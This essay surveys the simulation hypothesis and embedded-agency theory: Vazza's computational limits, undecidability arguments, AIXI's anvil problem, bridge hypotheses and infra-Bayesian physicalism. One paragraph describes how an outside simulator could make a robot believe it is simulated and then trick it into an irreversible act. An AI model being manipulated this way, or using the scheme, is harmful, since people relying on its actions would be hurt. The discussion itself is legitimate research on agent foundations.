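Physicists and philosophers have also tried to reason from the inner world to whatever runs it. The factor map constrains the substrate even without physics. Since it assigns one world state to each substrate state, two different world states need two different substrate states. A world that passes through 10²⁰ different states therefore cannot run on a machine with fewer, and the machine's states must follow one another in an order that matches the world's. The equation contains no sizes, distances or energies, so it alone cannot constrain those of the machine.

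Schwitzgebel shows how little this leaves. His substrate is an immaterial soul called Angel, which exists in time but has no size or position. Angel works as a Turing machine:

- Its moods serve as the machine's internal states. It starts in extreme sadness and halts at extreme happiness.
- Imagined musical notes serve as the symbols, and middle C is the blank.
- In place of a tape, Angel remembers which note goes with each whole number, and it moves along by adding one to a running total or subtracting one.

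One of Angel's rules might apply when Angel is 23% happy and associates the current number with the second E above middle C. Angel then associates that number with a G instead, becomes 52% happy and adds one to the total. If minds can run on any computer, Angel could run two people who lie in a meadow and watch the clouds. They could measure the meadow, though Angel takes up no space. Schwitzgebel wants to show that Kant's view, that space belongs to how things appear to us, might be true, and what that could amount to. He doesn't think that we live inside such an Angel.

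Schwitzgebel considers the objection that Angel must have space after all. Its program has to track which things are next to which for a thrown stone to land where it should, and perhaps space is just a stable pattern of such relations. He replies that we can instead define space partly by the experiences it gives us, in which case Angel has no space apart from the minds it runs. The objection is right that any substrate must encode the distances in the meadow, because they are structural facts. But Angel's own arrangement can be quite different. The numbers 2 and 3 are neighbours in its running total, yet they may store facts about two clouds that are kilometres apart. The people in the meadow can therefore infer that the substrate encodes their geometry, but not what geometry the substrate itself has, or whether it has one at all.

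Angel does need time, since computation seems to require one state to follow another. Kant held that time, too, is only a form in which things appear to us, and Schwitzgebel concedes that his example can't illustrate this.

### What it would cost to run the Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that the physics inside tells us a great deal about the outside. He starts from the principle that information is physical, so that any computer needs energy and time. A limit due to Jacob Bekenstein says how many bits a region of radius *R* with energy *E* can hold at most:

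*I* = 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2).

Erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of energy, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza assumes a computer as cold as the microwave background (2.7 kelvin) and calculates the energy needed to encode three systems.

| System | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
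| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth, coarser | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ J |

The first figure is about 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe. The second is comparable to the energy released by converting a cluster of some hundred thousand stars into energy. The third is only what the Sun radiates in two minutes, so Vazza rules out the coarser Earth on grounds of speed rather than energy.

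Vazza bases the simulation's resolution on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The shortest neutrino wavelength that the IceCube detector at the South Pole has recorded is about 10⁻²³ metres. Light crosses that distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, which Vazza uses as the time step. The fastest computer he can find in physics is a black hole about a nanometre in radius. Even in the faster of two versions, it would need 4 × 10¹³ seconds to simulate one second on Earth. Vazza converts this to 14 million years, but the correct figure is 1.3 million.

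The inhabitants could not notice the delay, because the speed of a substrate leaves no trace in the world it runs. The calculation shows that the simulators would have to wait an extraordinarily long time. It also assumes that the program updates every part of the Earth at every step. An IceCube record shows that a simulation must be able to produce a flash of the right brightness in the detector, at about the right rate for particles from each direction. To do that, it needs a rough map of the Earth's density, but it could leave out everything else about the interior.

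Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal, and an accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, explains their objection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 article started the modern debate, had already said that simulating a whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible. He required only that the simulated people notice no irregularities. The program could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when somebody looked through a microscope.

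Vazza had anticipated this. He thinks that giving many people a consistent shared experience soon requires a detailed model of the planet, at least once they do physics experiments. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without arguing for it. Vazza (2026) stood by his paper in a social media post.

Edge and Brown have the stronger argument here, but Bostrom's own text contains an exception that helps Vazza. People build devices that use unobserved microscopic processes to get results they can check independently. If a quantum computer finds the prime factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. A program that fills in details on demand still has to find the correct factors or alter what people remember of the check. The outside must therefore be capable of any computation whose result the inhabitants can verify. This constraint is far weaker than Vazza's, but it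 holds whatever the outer physics is.

Vazza acknowledges that his conclusion depends on assuming that the outside has our thermodynamics, quantum theory and gravity, with the same values for their constants. In a further calculation, he kept the laws but let six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, vary over 20 orders of magnitude. Among a million random universes, he found many that could run the coarser Earth in real time on a modest supply of power, though he doesn't claim that any of them could contain planets or life. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* offers no test for a universe with entirely different laws. It suggests that conscious creatures in the video game Pac-Man, for example, would measure energy in Power Pellets and would never guess that gravity exists.

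### Can a computer run what nobody can prove?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible.

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for proving things from them.
2. If such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, some true sentences in its language have no proof. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system cannot define truth for its own language, and Gregory Chaitin that it cannot settle claims above a certain level of complexity.
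3. A complete account of the universe therefore needs something that no algorithm can supply, a "truth predicate" that certifies the truths the system cannot prove.
4. This truth predicate is at work in nature, as curved geometry is in general relativity.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave this part out. Our universe is therefore not a simulation.

The Game of Life shows that a machine can run a world even when no algorithm can answer every question about that world's future. Since Life can contain a universal computer, no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether some other given pattern will ever appear. Any sound list of axioms about Life will leave some of these questions open. A laptop can still run Life without error, because it only has to count neighbours and work out the next step, without proving anything about the whole future. The blog post *Undecidability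 Does Not Kill Simulation* makes this objection by asking whether a limit on what a procedure can decide is also a limit on what a machine can execute. Kreinovich (2008) had made a similar point about theories of everything in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*. Physicists want to predict particular events, whereas Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved about general statements covering infinitely many cases.

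The second step also establishes less than the argument requires. Faizal and colleagues define the true sentences as those that hold of the natural numbers. Such truths are necessary, meaning that they hold in every world, including a simulated one. Faizal and colleagues say that the unprovable sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but they do not derive this. As evidence they cite problems in physics that no algorithm can solve in general, such as whether a quantum material has a gap above its lowest energy level. The proof that this problem is unsolvable concerns infinitely large materials, but every laboratory sample is finite.

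Physicists and philosophers have published replies, some more sympathetic than others. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls the paper an important step but asks for a clearer account of "non-algorithmic understanding", so that such understanding does not seem to depend on human minds. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts that undecidability matters in physics but rejects the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding as closer to theology or poetry.

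Others draw more cautious conclusions from the same theorems. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) argues that self-reference enters physics because observers are part of the universe they describe, and that a finite theory of everything is therefore impossible. Kiefer (2024), in *Gödel’s Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything*, concludes that we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one, unless spacetime is fundamentally discrete. Both conclusions limit what people can know or write down, but neither would stop a machine from computing the next step.

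Faizal and colleagues take a limit on proof from inside our world and apply it outside, as a limit on running a world. They also assume that whatever runs a simulation can do no more than a Turing machine. If our physics did contain something no Turing machine could reproduce, then our substrate, if we have one, would have to be more powerful than a Turing machine, and an outer world might contain such a substrate. We could also never be certain that we had found such physics, since any finite set of measurements is also the output of some program.

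### Bostrom's premise

Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to become able to run many simulations of people like us, almost none of those that survive want to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Müller breaks the reasoning into five premises: conscious minds can be simulated, technology will keep advancing, many advanced civilisations survive, many of them want to run simulations, and anyone who knows that most minds are simulated should believe that theirs probably is too.

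Godfrey-Smith's doubts about software minds count against the first premise, and Müller rejects the last. In his theory, what you should expect next depends on what induction predicts from your self state, regardless of how many copies of you are running on computers. The remaining premises describe what computers can do and what their owners are likely to want, and all our evidence for them comes from this world. If we are simulated, the civilisation that matters is the one outside, which we have never observed.

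The simulation argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world gives us reason to doubt that picture. Godfrey-Smith objects that someone who suspects they live in a simulation should also suspect their memories and background knowledge, including their beliefs about what simulators want. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* lists the same worry among its questions. Godfrey-Smith also asks why anyone would build so many complete worlds. If the answer is that nobody knows what simulators might want, he objects that the argument no longer rests on our picture of the world.

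A defender of Bostrom can reply by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computers and civilisations is about the real ones, and we can judge his premises by it. If we are simulated, the third of his alternatives is already true. In both cases, this objection does not undermine his conclusion that one of the three alternatives holds. However, the reply does not give the probability that we are simulated. Chalmers puts it at about 25%, and any such figure relies on an estimate of how many simulations there are, which is a fact about the outside.

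Bostrom and Vazza both take our physics as a guide to the simulators' physics. Bostrom infers that simulations need little enough computation to be common, and Vazza infers that they are impossible. They disagree because Bostrom's simulation only has to be convincing to the people inside it, while Vazza's has to compute the planet they live on.

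## How does a reasoner divide its data between the world and its own hardware?

An agent infers everything it believes about the laws of its world, or about a machine that might run them, from readings that its own hardware produced. Each reading depends on what happened and on how the hardware recorded it. An astronomer who finds a dark spot in the same corner of every photograph blames the camera rather than the sky, with little thought. But writing down a general rule for such judgements is hard, and the best-known mathematical theory of ideal learning doesn't contain one.

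### A reading that flips

Suppose an agent has a single sensor pointed at a lamp. The sensor should read 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and so far it has given

1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0.

The lamp may go off at every fifth step, which would be a law about the lamp. Or the lamp may always be on while the sensor inverts every fifth reading, which would be an artefact of the agent's hardware. Both explanations fit the record and predict the next zero at step 20. They make the same predictions for all later readings from this sensor, so waiting for more of them won't show which explanation is correct.

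A second sensor pointed at the same lamp can distinguish a lamp that goes off from a faulty sensor. If the lamp goes off, both sensors will read 0 at step 20. If the lamp stays on and only the old sensor is faulty, the new one will read 1. The result isn't conclusive, because two sensors of the same design may share a fault. The lamp could also go off at exactly the steps when the new sensor wrongly reports light, though that would be an unlikely coincidence. Anything that responds to the lamp can serve as the second sensor, such as a moth that settles when the light goes out.

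### One program for everything

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could predict any record of this kind. *Solomonoff induction* considers every program that a universal computer can run and gives a program of *l* bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each additional bit halves the weight. If *x* is the record so far, let

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum includes every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then *M*(*x*0)/*M*(*x*), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next.

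The method guarantees that if some program of 1,000 bits gives the right readings, the learner's total surprise will never exceed 1,000 bits, however long the record grows. One bit is the surprise of an event to which the learner gave a probability of one half. After a few rounds with the lamp, the learner will predict the zeros almost perfectly.

But this success leaves open what causes the zeros. Two programs could each compute what the lamp does and then convert that into a reading. One uses 60 bits to describe a flickering lamp and 20 to describe a sensor that copies it. The other uses 20 bits for a steady lamp and 60 for a sensor that inverts every fifth reading. The formula depends only on total length, and both programs are 80 bits long, so both have the weight 2⁻⁸⁰. Since they print the same record, no reading will ever change their relative weight. The shortest program probably has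 no such separate parts. It counts to five and prints a zero, and a human reader could take it as a description of either the lamp or the sensor.

The guarantee doesn't cover this question. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when a learner's hypotheses don't include the true world, it may still predict well while estimating hidden quantities badly and misidentifying causes. Whether the lamp went off is one such hidden quantity. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so its hypotheses usually won't include the true world.

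### The anvil

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's scheme. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs that accept actions and return percepts. It chooses its next action as follows.

1. Keep every program that would have returned exactly the percepts received so far, given the actions taken so far, and weight it by its length as before.
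2. Use these programs to calculate how likely each future percept is after each possible action.
3. Work backwards from the end of the planning period. Find the best last action for every situation that could have arisen by then, next the best action before that, and so on back to the present.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer could complete this calculation, but a computer could run each program on AIXI's list, so AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

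The best-known consequence is the *anvil problem*. Suppose somebody gives AIXI a robot body, rewards it for carrying out experiments and leaves an anvil within reach. A program on AIXI's list may simulate the whole room, including the anvil and the computer that AIXI runs on. But the program receives AIXI's actions from outside the simulation, so even after the simulated anvil has crushed the simulated computer, the program still takes the next action as input and returns the next percept. If AIXI relies on such hypotheses, it may drop the anvil on itself to see what happens.

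A program could also stop returning percepts when the anvil lands. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow the interaction to end, so the probabilities of the next symbol may add up to less than one. However, the instruction to stop takes extra bits, and nothing in AIXI's experience favours programs that contain it, because AIXI has never experienced an end and can no longer learn once the anvil lands.

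Milder damage is even harder for AIXI to represent. Suppose a blow would leave the computer running but make it choose badly from then on. In step 3, AIXI assumes it will pick the best available action at every later time step. No program on its list can represent the bad choices, because the programs output only percepts, not AIXI's actions. AIXI would therefore have no reason to protect or improve its ability to reason.

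A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), an essay about agents that cannot locate their own computations in the world, thinks the problem is less deep than the essay suggests. The commenter argues that a Cartesian agent can represent its destruction as a state of the world in which it permanently loses the ability to gain reward, and that a clever enough agent will learn a model of itself if one would improve its predictions. Humans also start out as dualists, the commenter says, and even people who believe in souls know that drugs and head injuries affect thinking. The commenter adds that any learner needs prior knowledge or supervision in a world where one mistake can be fatal.

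The last point is right, so the anvil alone is not a fair test of Cartesian agents. An agent that has seen anvils crush other robots could also learn to avoid them. Bensinger answers that knowing when you will die is only a small part of what is missing, since an agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its computations. The example of the damaged computer supports him, because it concerns AIXI's own future choices. None of its hypotheses cover those choices, so more data of the same kind would not help.

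### Making the actions part of the world

The most direct fix is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's formula to a single record of its actions and percepts, so the same program has to account for both.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest world there is, in which each percept repeats the action just taken. If the agent presses 1, it sees 1. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses include a very short program for this world, so it soon learns to predict what it will see. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI fails to do so for some sequences of actions. Its probability for the correct next percept keeps dropping noticeably below one, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Part of the trouble is that joint AIXI also weights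 hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a program that predicts the percepts perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly.

The learner does better if it rescales Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. Without rescaling, they add up to less than one, because some programs print the record so far and then nothing more. With it, the learner eventually predicts the percepts of every deterministic world that a program can compute, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to worlds that involve chance, and they think it unlikely.

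Their negative result is a worst case, since it concerns specially chosen action sequences that no computer could produce, and joint AIXI may never produce one. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in ordinary worlds is an open question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that joint AIXI's hypotheses need not include the history of its own interaction with a simple world. The paper still favours the general idea of a joint belief about agent and environment, because a Cartesian agent can't reason properly about a world that contains other agents who decide as it does. For example, if your twin will probably choose whatever you choose, your choice is evidence about hers.

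Wyeth and Hutter prefer *reflective AIXI*, whose hypotheses can consult an oracle. The oracle answers questions about machines that themselves use the oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The agent is then the same kind of thing as its hypotheses and can appear in them. It still needs unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring make a more radical proposal, in which the agent consists only of some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. This captures embeddedness completely, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's proposal measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a designer outside the world.

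Joint and reflective AIXI treat the agent's choices as part of the world but take its percepts as given. Neither would be any better at deciding between the lamp and the sensor, because both still score whole programs.

### Cai's nine tiles

Bensinger splits a hypothesis into two parts. One part describes a physical world, and the other is a *bridge hypothesis*, a revisable belief about how physical states give rise to the agent's own data. He illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai.

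Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a cellular automaton with three rows of three tiles, each white, grey or black. Diagonal neighbours have no effect on each other, so Cai can sense only the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It experiences them in that order as patches of cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it wants to predict the next four patches.

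Under **Hypothesis A**, the bridge is simple. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The physics is more complicated:

- when a grey tile and a white tile touch, each takes on the other's shade;
- but a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black;
- a black tile between two white tiles turns white;
- but it stays black if a third white tile touches it.

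Under **Hypothesis B**, the physics has only the first of these rules. The bridge is the same as before, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

The table shows both hypotheses at each step. Cai's own tile and the bottom row stay black, so the table lists only the other five tiles, in the order west, north-west, north, north-east, east (w = white, g = grey, b = black).

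| Step | What Cai sees | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w w g | w w w w g |
| 2 | CYYY | w w w g w | w w w g w |
| 3 | CYCM | w w b w g | w w g w g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w w g w | w g w g w |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | w w b w g | g w g w g |

At step 3 Cai sees cyan in the north. According to A, a law of the world has turned the northern tile black. According to B, the tile is grey and Cai's hardware misreports it. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they differ on the north-western tile at step 4, which Cai cannot see. At step 5 this difference affects the western tile, so Cai should see yellow there if A is true and magenta if B is true.

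So Cai is better off than the agent with one lamp and one sensor. If Cai is wrong about its own senses, it must also assume the wrong physics, which eventually leads to a wrong prediction somewhere else. The two lamp hypotheses always predict the same readings, because the lamp affects nothing but the sensor.

If Cai sees magenta in the west, it could still keep A's laws by supposing that its western sensor has begun to fail as well. How readily it should do so depends on how much complexity it tolerates in a bridge, and Bensinger warns against both extremes. An agent that tolerates too much complexity can defend any physics. It could believe that the universe is a single apricot and that each of its atoms has its own elaborate link to some experience. An agent that insists on the simplest possible bridge will conclude that the world consists of things shaped exactly like its experiences,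 so Cai would believe that only four coloured patches exist.

Solomonoff induction has no special protection against either mistake, because it penalises each bit of a hypothesis equally, whether that bit describes physics or the bridge from physics to the agent's data. Bensinger's proposal would let designers treat the two differently, for instance by building in the expectation that laws are the same everywhere and senses have quirks. But he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, and that weighting would decide many of the cases that the data leave open.

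Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis that links its experience to its own hardware. A single black tile can't do the reasoning that Cai does, so either Cai's computations take place outside the grid or the world is finer than Cai believes. A real machine might examine itself under a microscope and find transistors at high and low voltage. It would still need a hypothesis about whether it experiences a high voltage as a 1 or a 0. The designers could fix the answer in advance, but they would need to be certain of the physics, and a repair or upgrade might make the answer false.

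Demski and Garrabrant describe the same arrangement, in which a bridge connects the agent's introspective self-knowledge to its hypotheses about the universe. They are not sure it is the right one, because it isn't how we imagine babies learning and it requires the agent to describe each possible world as if from outside. They find this a strange requirement for an agent that has only ever been inside its world.

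### What a bridge costs

Cai's bridge has three entries and at most one exception, but a robot's bridge would have to start from quantum fields, pick out one camera among all the matter in the universe, translate its state into pixel values, and do the reverse for the robot's movements. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think specifying this would probably take more bits than specifying the laws of physics. The usual reason for preferring short programs is that the world seems to follow simple laws, but most of this program would then have nothing to do with those laws.

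A Solomonoff learner can overcome a bridge of 1,000 bits with a one-off 1,000 bits of surprise, which is negligible over a lifetime. Kosoy and Appel argue that realistic learners often incur much more than one bit of surprise per bit of description. For example, a six-digit password contains only about 20 bits of information, but somebody who learns from each wrong guess only that it was wrong may need a million attempts.

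They also describe a mistake that doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns. Somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that the usual physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant then doubles. To a physicist this is absurd, since the laws of nature don't depend on one covered camera. But the robot's programs already produce a list of pixels, so a clause that begins "if all of these are black" takes few extra bits. If it takes 20, the robot will give the absurd hypothesis about a millionth of the weight it gives normal physics, and it can invent many others with clauses just as short. If the hypothesis were written in terms of quantum fields, the clause would have to describe the camera from scratch, and the hypothesis would have negligible weight.

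The robot has mistaken something special about its hardware for something special about the world. Kosoy and Appel trace this mistake to the Cartesian starting point, which treats the agent's observations as the basic facts and physics as a device for predicting them. They add that such an agent can't make sense of theories about its own origin, such as evolution, because it takes its existence for granted.

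A short bridge could also lead an agent to believe that it lives in a simulation. Suppose that somebody in another universe simulates the robot's surroundings and stores the camera's readings somewhere very easy to specify. The program for that universe then needs only a short bridge, so a Cartesian robot may become almost certain that it is inside the simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could then make it depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that the robot acts on a false prediction and does something irreversible. Bostrom's simulation argument depends on the number of simulated people, but here one simulation is enough because the robot's method of scoring hypotheses favours it.

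### Looking for your own program

Supporters of *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reply that an agent doesn't need a bridge. An updateless agent chooses a plan that assigns an action to every input it might receive. To evaluate a plan, it works out what would happen in each possible universe if its program computed that plan. It never has to decide which object in the universe it is, or how grey tiles become magenta patches, because the evaluation already includes the plan's consequences wherever its program runs.

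The theory leaves the hard parts to a mathematical reasoning ability that nobody has built. That ability would have to identify which physical processes amount to running the agent's program and which events count as its inputs, even though nothing in the physics marks where the senses begin. If somebody swapped yellow and magenta both in Cai's senses and in Cai's plan, it would have to treat the two cases as the same. The theory also leaves open which universes the agent should consider and how likely each one is.

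Kosoy and Appel try to supply one of these missing parts, a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. An agent that knows its own source code can use such a definition to search for itself in a hypothesis about the world.

Each hypothesis in this framework combines a belief about physics with a belief about computation. Let Φ be the set of physical histories that the hypothesis allows, and let Γ be the set of all assignments of outputs to programs. Most members of Γ are false, such as those in which a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 16. The hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ because physical events can depend on what programs return. For example, when a calculator works out 7 × 9, the number on its screen depends on the program's output.

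The *bridge transform* takes such a belief and adds a third item, a subset α of Γ that contains every assignment of outputs compatible with the physical history. If all the members of α agree about a program's output, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an April 2025 post that revises the theory, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If members of α disagreed about the product, it would mean that nobody had ever entered the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 things in seven rows of nine.

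In practice, the test is whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a light is either green or red, and it is green with probability 90% if a program returns 1 and 30% if it returns 0. Whatever the output, the light has at least a 30% chance of being green and at least a 10% chance of being red. Together these make up 40% of the probability that doesn't depend on the output, so the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most 40%.

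In *14*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains how an agent uses this to predict what it will see, taking a red room as her example. The agent considers its program with a red room as the input, and supposes first that the output is to raise its left hand, then that it is to raise its right. If a hypothesis implies that the physical universe would differ between the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the agent's program on a red room, and the agent should expect to see one. The same test applies to every hypothesis, so none gains weight by having a short bridge.

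Applied to Cai, this would mean that Hypothesis B would treat the misreading of grey tiles in the north as a physical fact about a sensor rather than a clause in a bridge. The sensor would feed "cyan" into Cai's program when the northern tile is grey, and Cai would have to describe it in the same terms as everything else. Cai would still have to choose between an odd law and an odd sensor, but both options would be descriptions of one physical world, and neither would give Cai's experiences a special place.

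The method assumes that the agent knows its own source code. This is reasonable for software, since a program can arrange to have a copy of its own text, but less safe for hardware. If a fault makes the processor carry out a slightly different program, the universe isn't running the one the agent is looking for. Kosoy and Appel partly allow for this. When they evaluate a plan, they require the agent to follow it only in histories where its computer has given correct results and its memories are of things it really did. Without the condition on memory, they argue, an agent would be responsible for copies that somebody had started up with false memories, and could never trust its own memory enough to learn.

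### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

Kosoy and Appel's agents use *infra-Bayesian* beliefs instead of ordinary probabilities. Such a belief is roughly a set of probability distributions, with no weighting by how likely each is to be right. The agent picks the plan whose worst expected result across the set is best.

A short calculation shows why the bridge transform needs such sets. Suppose that the physical world is exactly the same whether a program returns 0 or 1. Nothing depends on the program, so the agent should be free to conclude that the universe doesn't run it. Now give the agent an ordinary belief, with a probability of ½ for each output. By the definition of the transform, a program may count as not run only if we can reassign its output at will and still have a belief that the original one allows. Let *m* be the probability that the universe doesn't run the program,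 and let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the probabilities that it runs the program and gets 0 or 1. If we set the output to 0 wherever the program isn't run, all of *m* joins *a*₀. The original belief gives the output 0 no more than ½, so

*m* + *a*₀ ≤ ½, and likewise *m* + *a*₁ ≤ ½.

Adding these gives 2*m* + *a*₀ + *a*₁ ≤ 1. But *m*, *a*₀ and *a*₁ add up to 1, so *m* must be zero. An agent with ordinary odds would have to be certain that the universe runs a program that leaves no trace in it. If its belief is instead the set of all odds from 0 to 100%, both limits rise to 1 and *m* can take any value.

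Filan suggests a simpler approach: average over the set and use the result as an ordinary belief. Kosoy replies that this defeats the purpose of using a set. Suppose the even bits of a string follow a learnable pattern, while the odd bits follow no pattern in the agent's prior. An ordinary learner that treats the odd bits as coin flips may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because its errors about the odd bits distort the weights of all its hypotheses. A learner with a set of distributions can leave the odd bits' distribution unspecified and still learn the even bits.

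Wyeth and Hutter's result about joint AIXI is an example of this, with the agent's actions as the odd bits and its percepts as the even bits. But their other theorem limits Kosoy's point, because after rescaling, an ordinary learner does learn the even bits whenever a program can compute them from what came before. The need for sets is clearer in the calculation about programs that leave no trace than in learning in general.

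### Programs nobody can rule out

The transform sets only a lower limit on what the universe runs. In the example with the green light, the probability that the program runs is at least 60% and could be as high as 100%. Kosoy tells Filan that an agent can always imagine a more detailed description of the same universe. Something smaller than quantum fields might carry out further computations that our physics leaves out, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

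Kosoy and Appel's agents also value only computations, and not the physical things that carry them out. Their values therefore still apply when better physics drops objects that older physics contained. But an agent that always plans for the worst case can't work towards stopping a program if it can never rule out that the program is running anyway. The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, is that their agents can prefer that a program runs, or be indifferent, but can't prefer that it doesn't run. For a selfish agent, no outcome can then be worse than death. Kosoy calls this the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. She and Appel suggest several explanations, one of which is that something is wrong with the formalism. Faster learning than Cartesian agents was one of the reasons for replacing bridge rules, but they had not yet proved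 that their agents achieve it.

The 2025 revision removes the restriction by replacing the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts only from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more programs than the evidence requires. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a repair of this kind and expected it to make learning harder. With the original transform, a more detailed description of the world only narrows the agent's earlier beliefs, but with the conservative one it can overturn them. An agent that knew water only as a continuous fluid might conclude that no computation was happening in it, and would have to retract that conclusion when it discovered the molecules.

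## What can an agent do to separate its own hardware from the world?

Cai can only watch its four patches and wait for a step where its two hypotheses disagree. An agent that can move can also change its readings deliberately and find out which outside changes it can undo.

### Changes that a movement can undo

If a red ball in front of you rolls a metre to the left, the light on your retina changes. It also changes if the ball stays put and turns blue, and you can't tell from the impressions alone which change is spatial. But if you walk a metre to the left after the ball has rolled, you get your old impressions back, while no movement of yours will turn a blue ball red. Poincaré thought our idea of space comes from this difference, and Einstein agreed with him in his *Princeton Lectures*.

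To use the difference, you have to know which changes you caused. Poincaré's criterion is that your own movements are voluntary and come with muscular sensations. A being that never moved could not apply this criterion, so he thought it would never acquire the idea of space, however good its eyes were.

A rolling red ball and a sliding green box may produce impressions that have nothing in common. We say that they moved in the same way because the same movement of our body corrects both. We can also leave out much of the body. Each muscle has its own sensation, so a space made of muscular sensations would have as many dimensions as we have muscles. But only movements that carry the sense organs along together, as if they were one rigid body, can correct the displacement of a solid object.

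### Counting the dimensions of space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a procedure that lets the brain of a simulated organism work out how many kinds of rigid movement its space allows, without knowing what its inputs or outputs are connected to. In ordinary space the answer should be six, because a solid body can move in three directions and turn about three axes. The documentation of a later implementation, the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, gives the steps.

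1. Keep the motor command constant while the surroundings change, and discard every input that stays the same. Such inputs report on the agent's own body, for example on the angle of a joint.
2. While the surroundings are still, issue many small random commands and count the independent ways in which the remaining inputs vary. Call this number *m*.
3. Keep the command constant again and count the independent ways in which the inputs vary as the surroundings change. Call this number *e*.
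4. Let both change at once and count again, which gives *b*.
5. The changes that the agent can compensate have the dimension *d* = *m* + *e* − *b*.

The formula works because the agent can undo an outside change only if its own movements can produce the same variation in the inputs. That variation appears in both steps 2 and 3, so *m* + *e* includes it twice, while *b* includes it once. In the same way, two planes that cross in a room meet in a line, which has dimension 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

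For example, suppose an eye slides along a rail and faces a lamp on a parallel rail. The eye has enough light-sensitive cells to register where the lamp's image falls and how bright it is.

| What the agent can do | What the lamp can do | *m* | *e* | *b* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slide | slide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| slide and squint | slide | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| slide and squint | slide and dim | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

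An agent that can only slide its eye along the rail correctly finds one dimension. It would find the same if six muscles moved the eye, because the procedure counts the ways the inputs vary, however many muscles are involved. If the agent can also squint, *m* and *b* rise by the same amount and the count stays at one, because nothing the lamp does can match the effect of squinting. Once the lamp can dim, the agent can compensate by opening its eye wider, so brightness counts as a second dimension.

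Without step 1, the procedure would find no space. If the agent kept an input that measures the eye's position on the rail, no movement of the lamp could change that input the way sliding the eye does. The first row would then read 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

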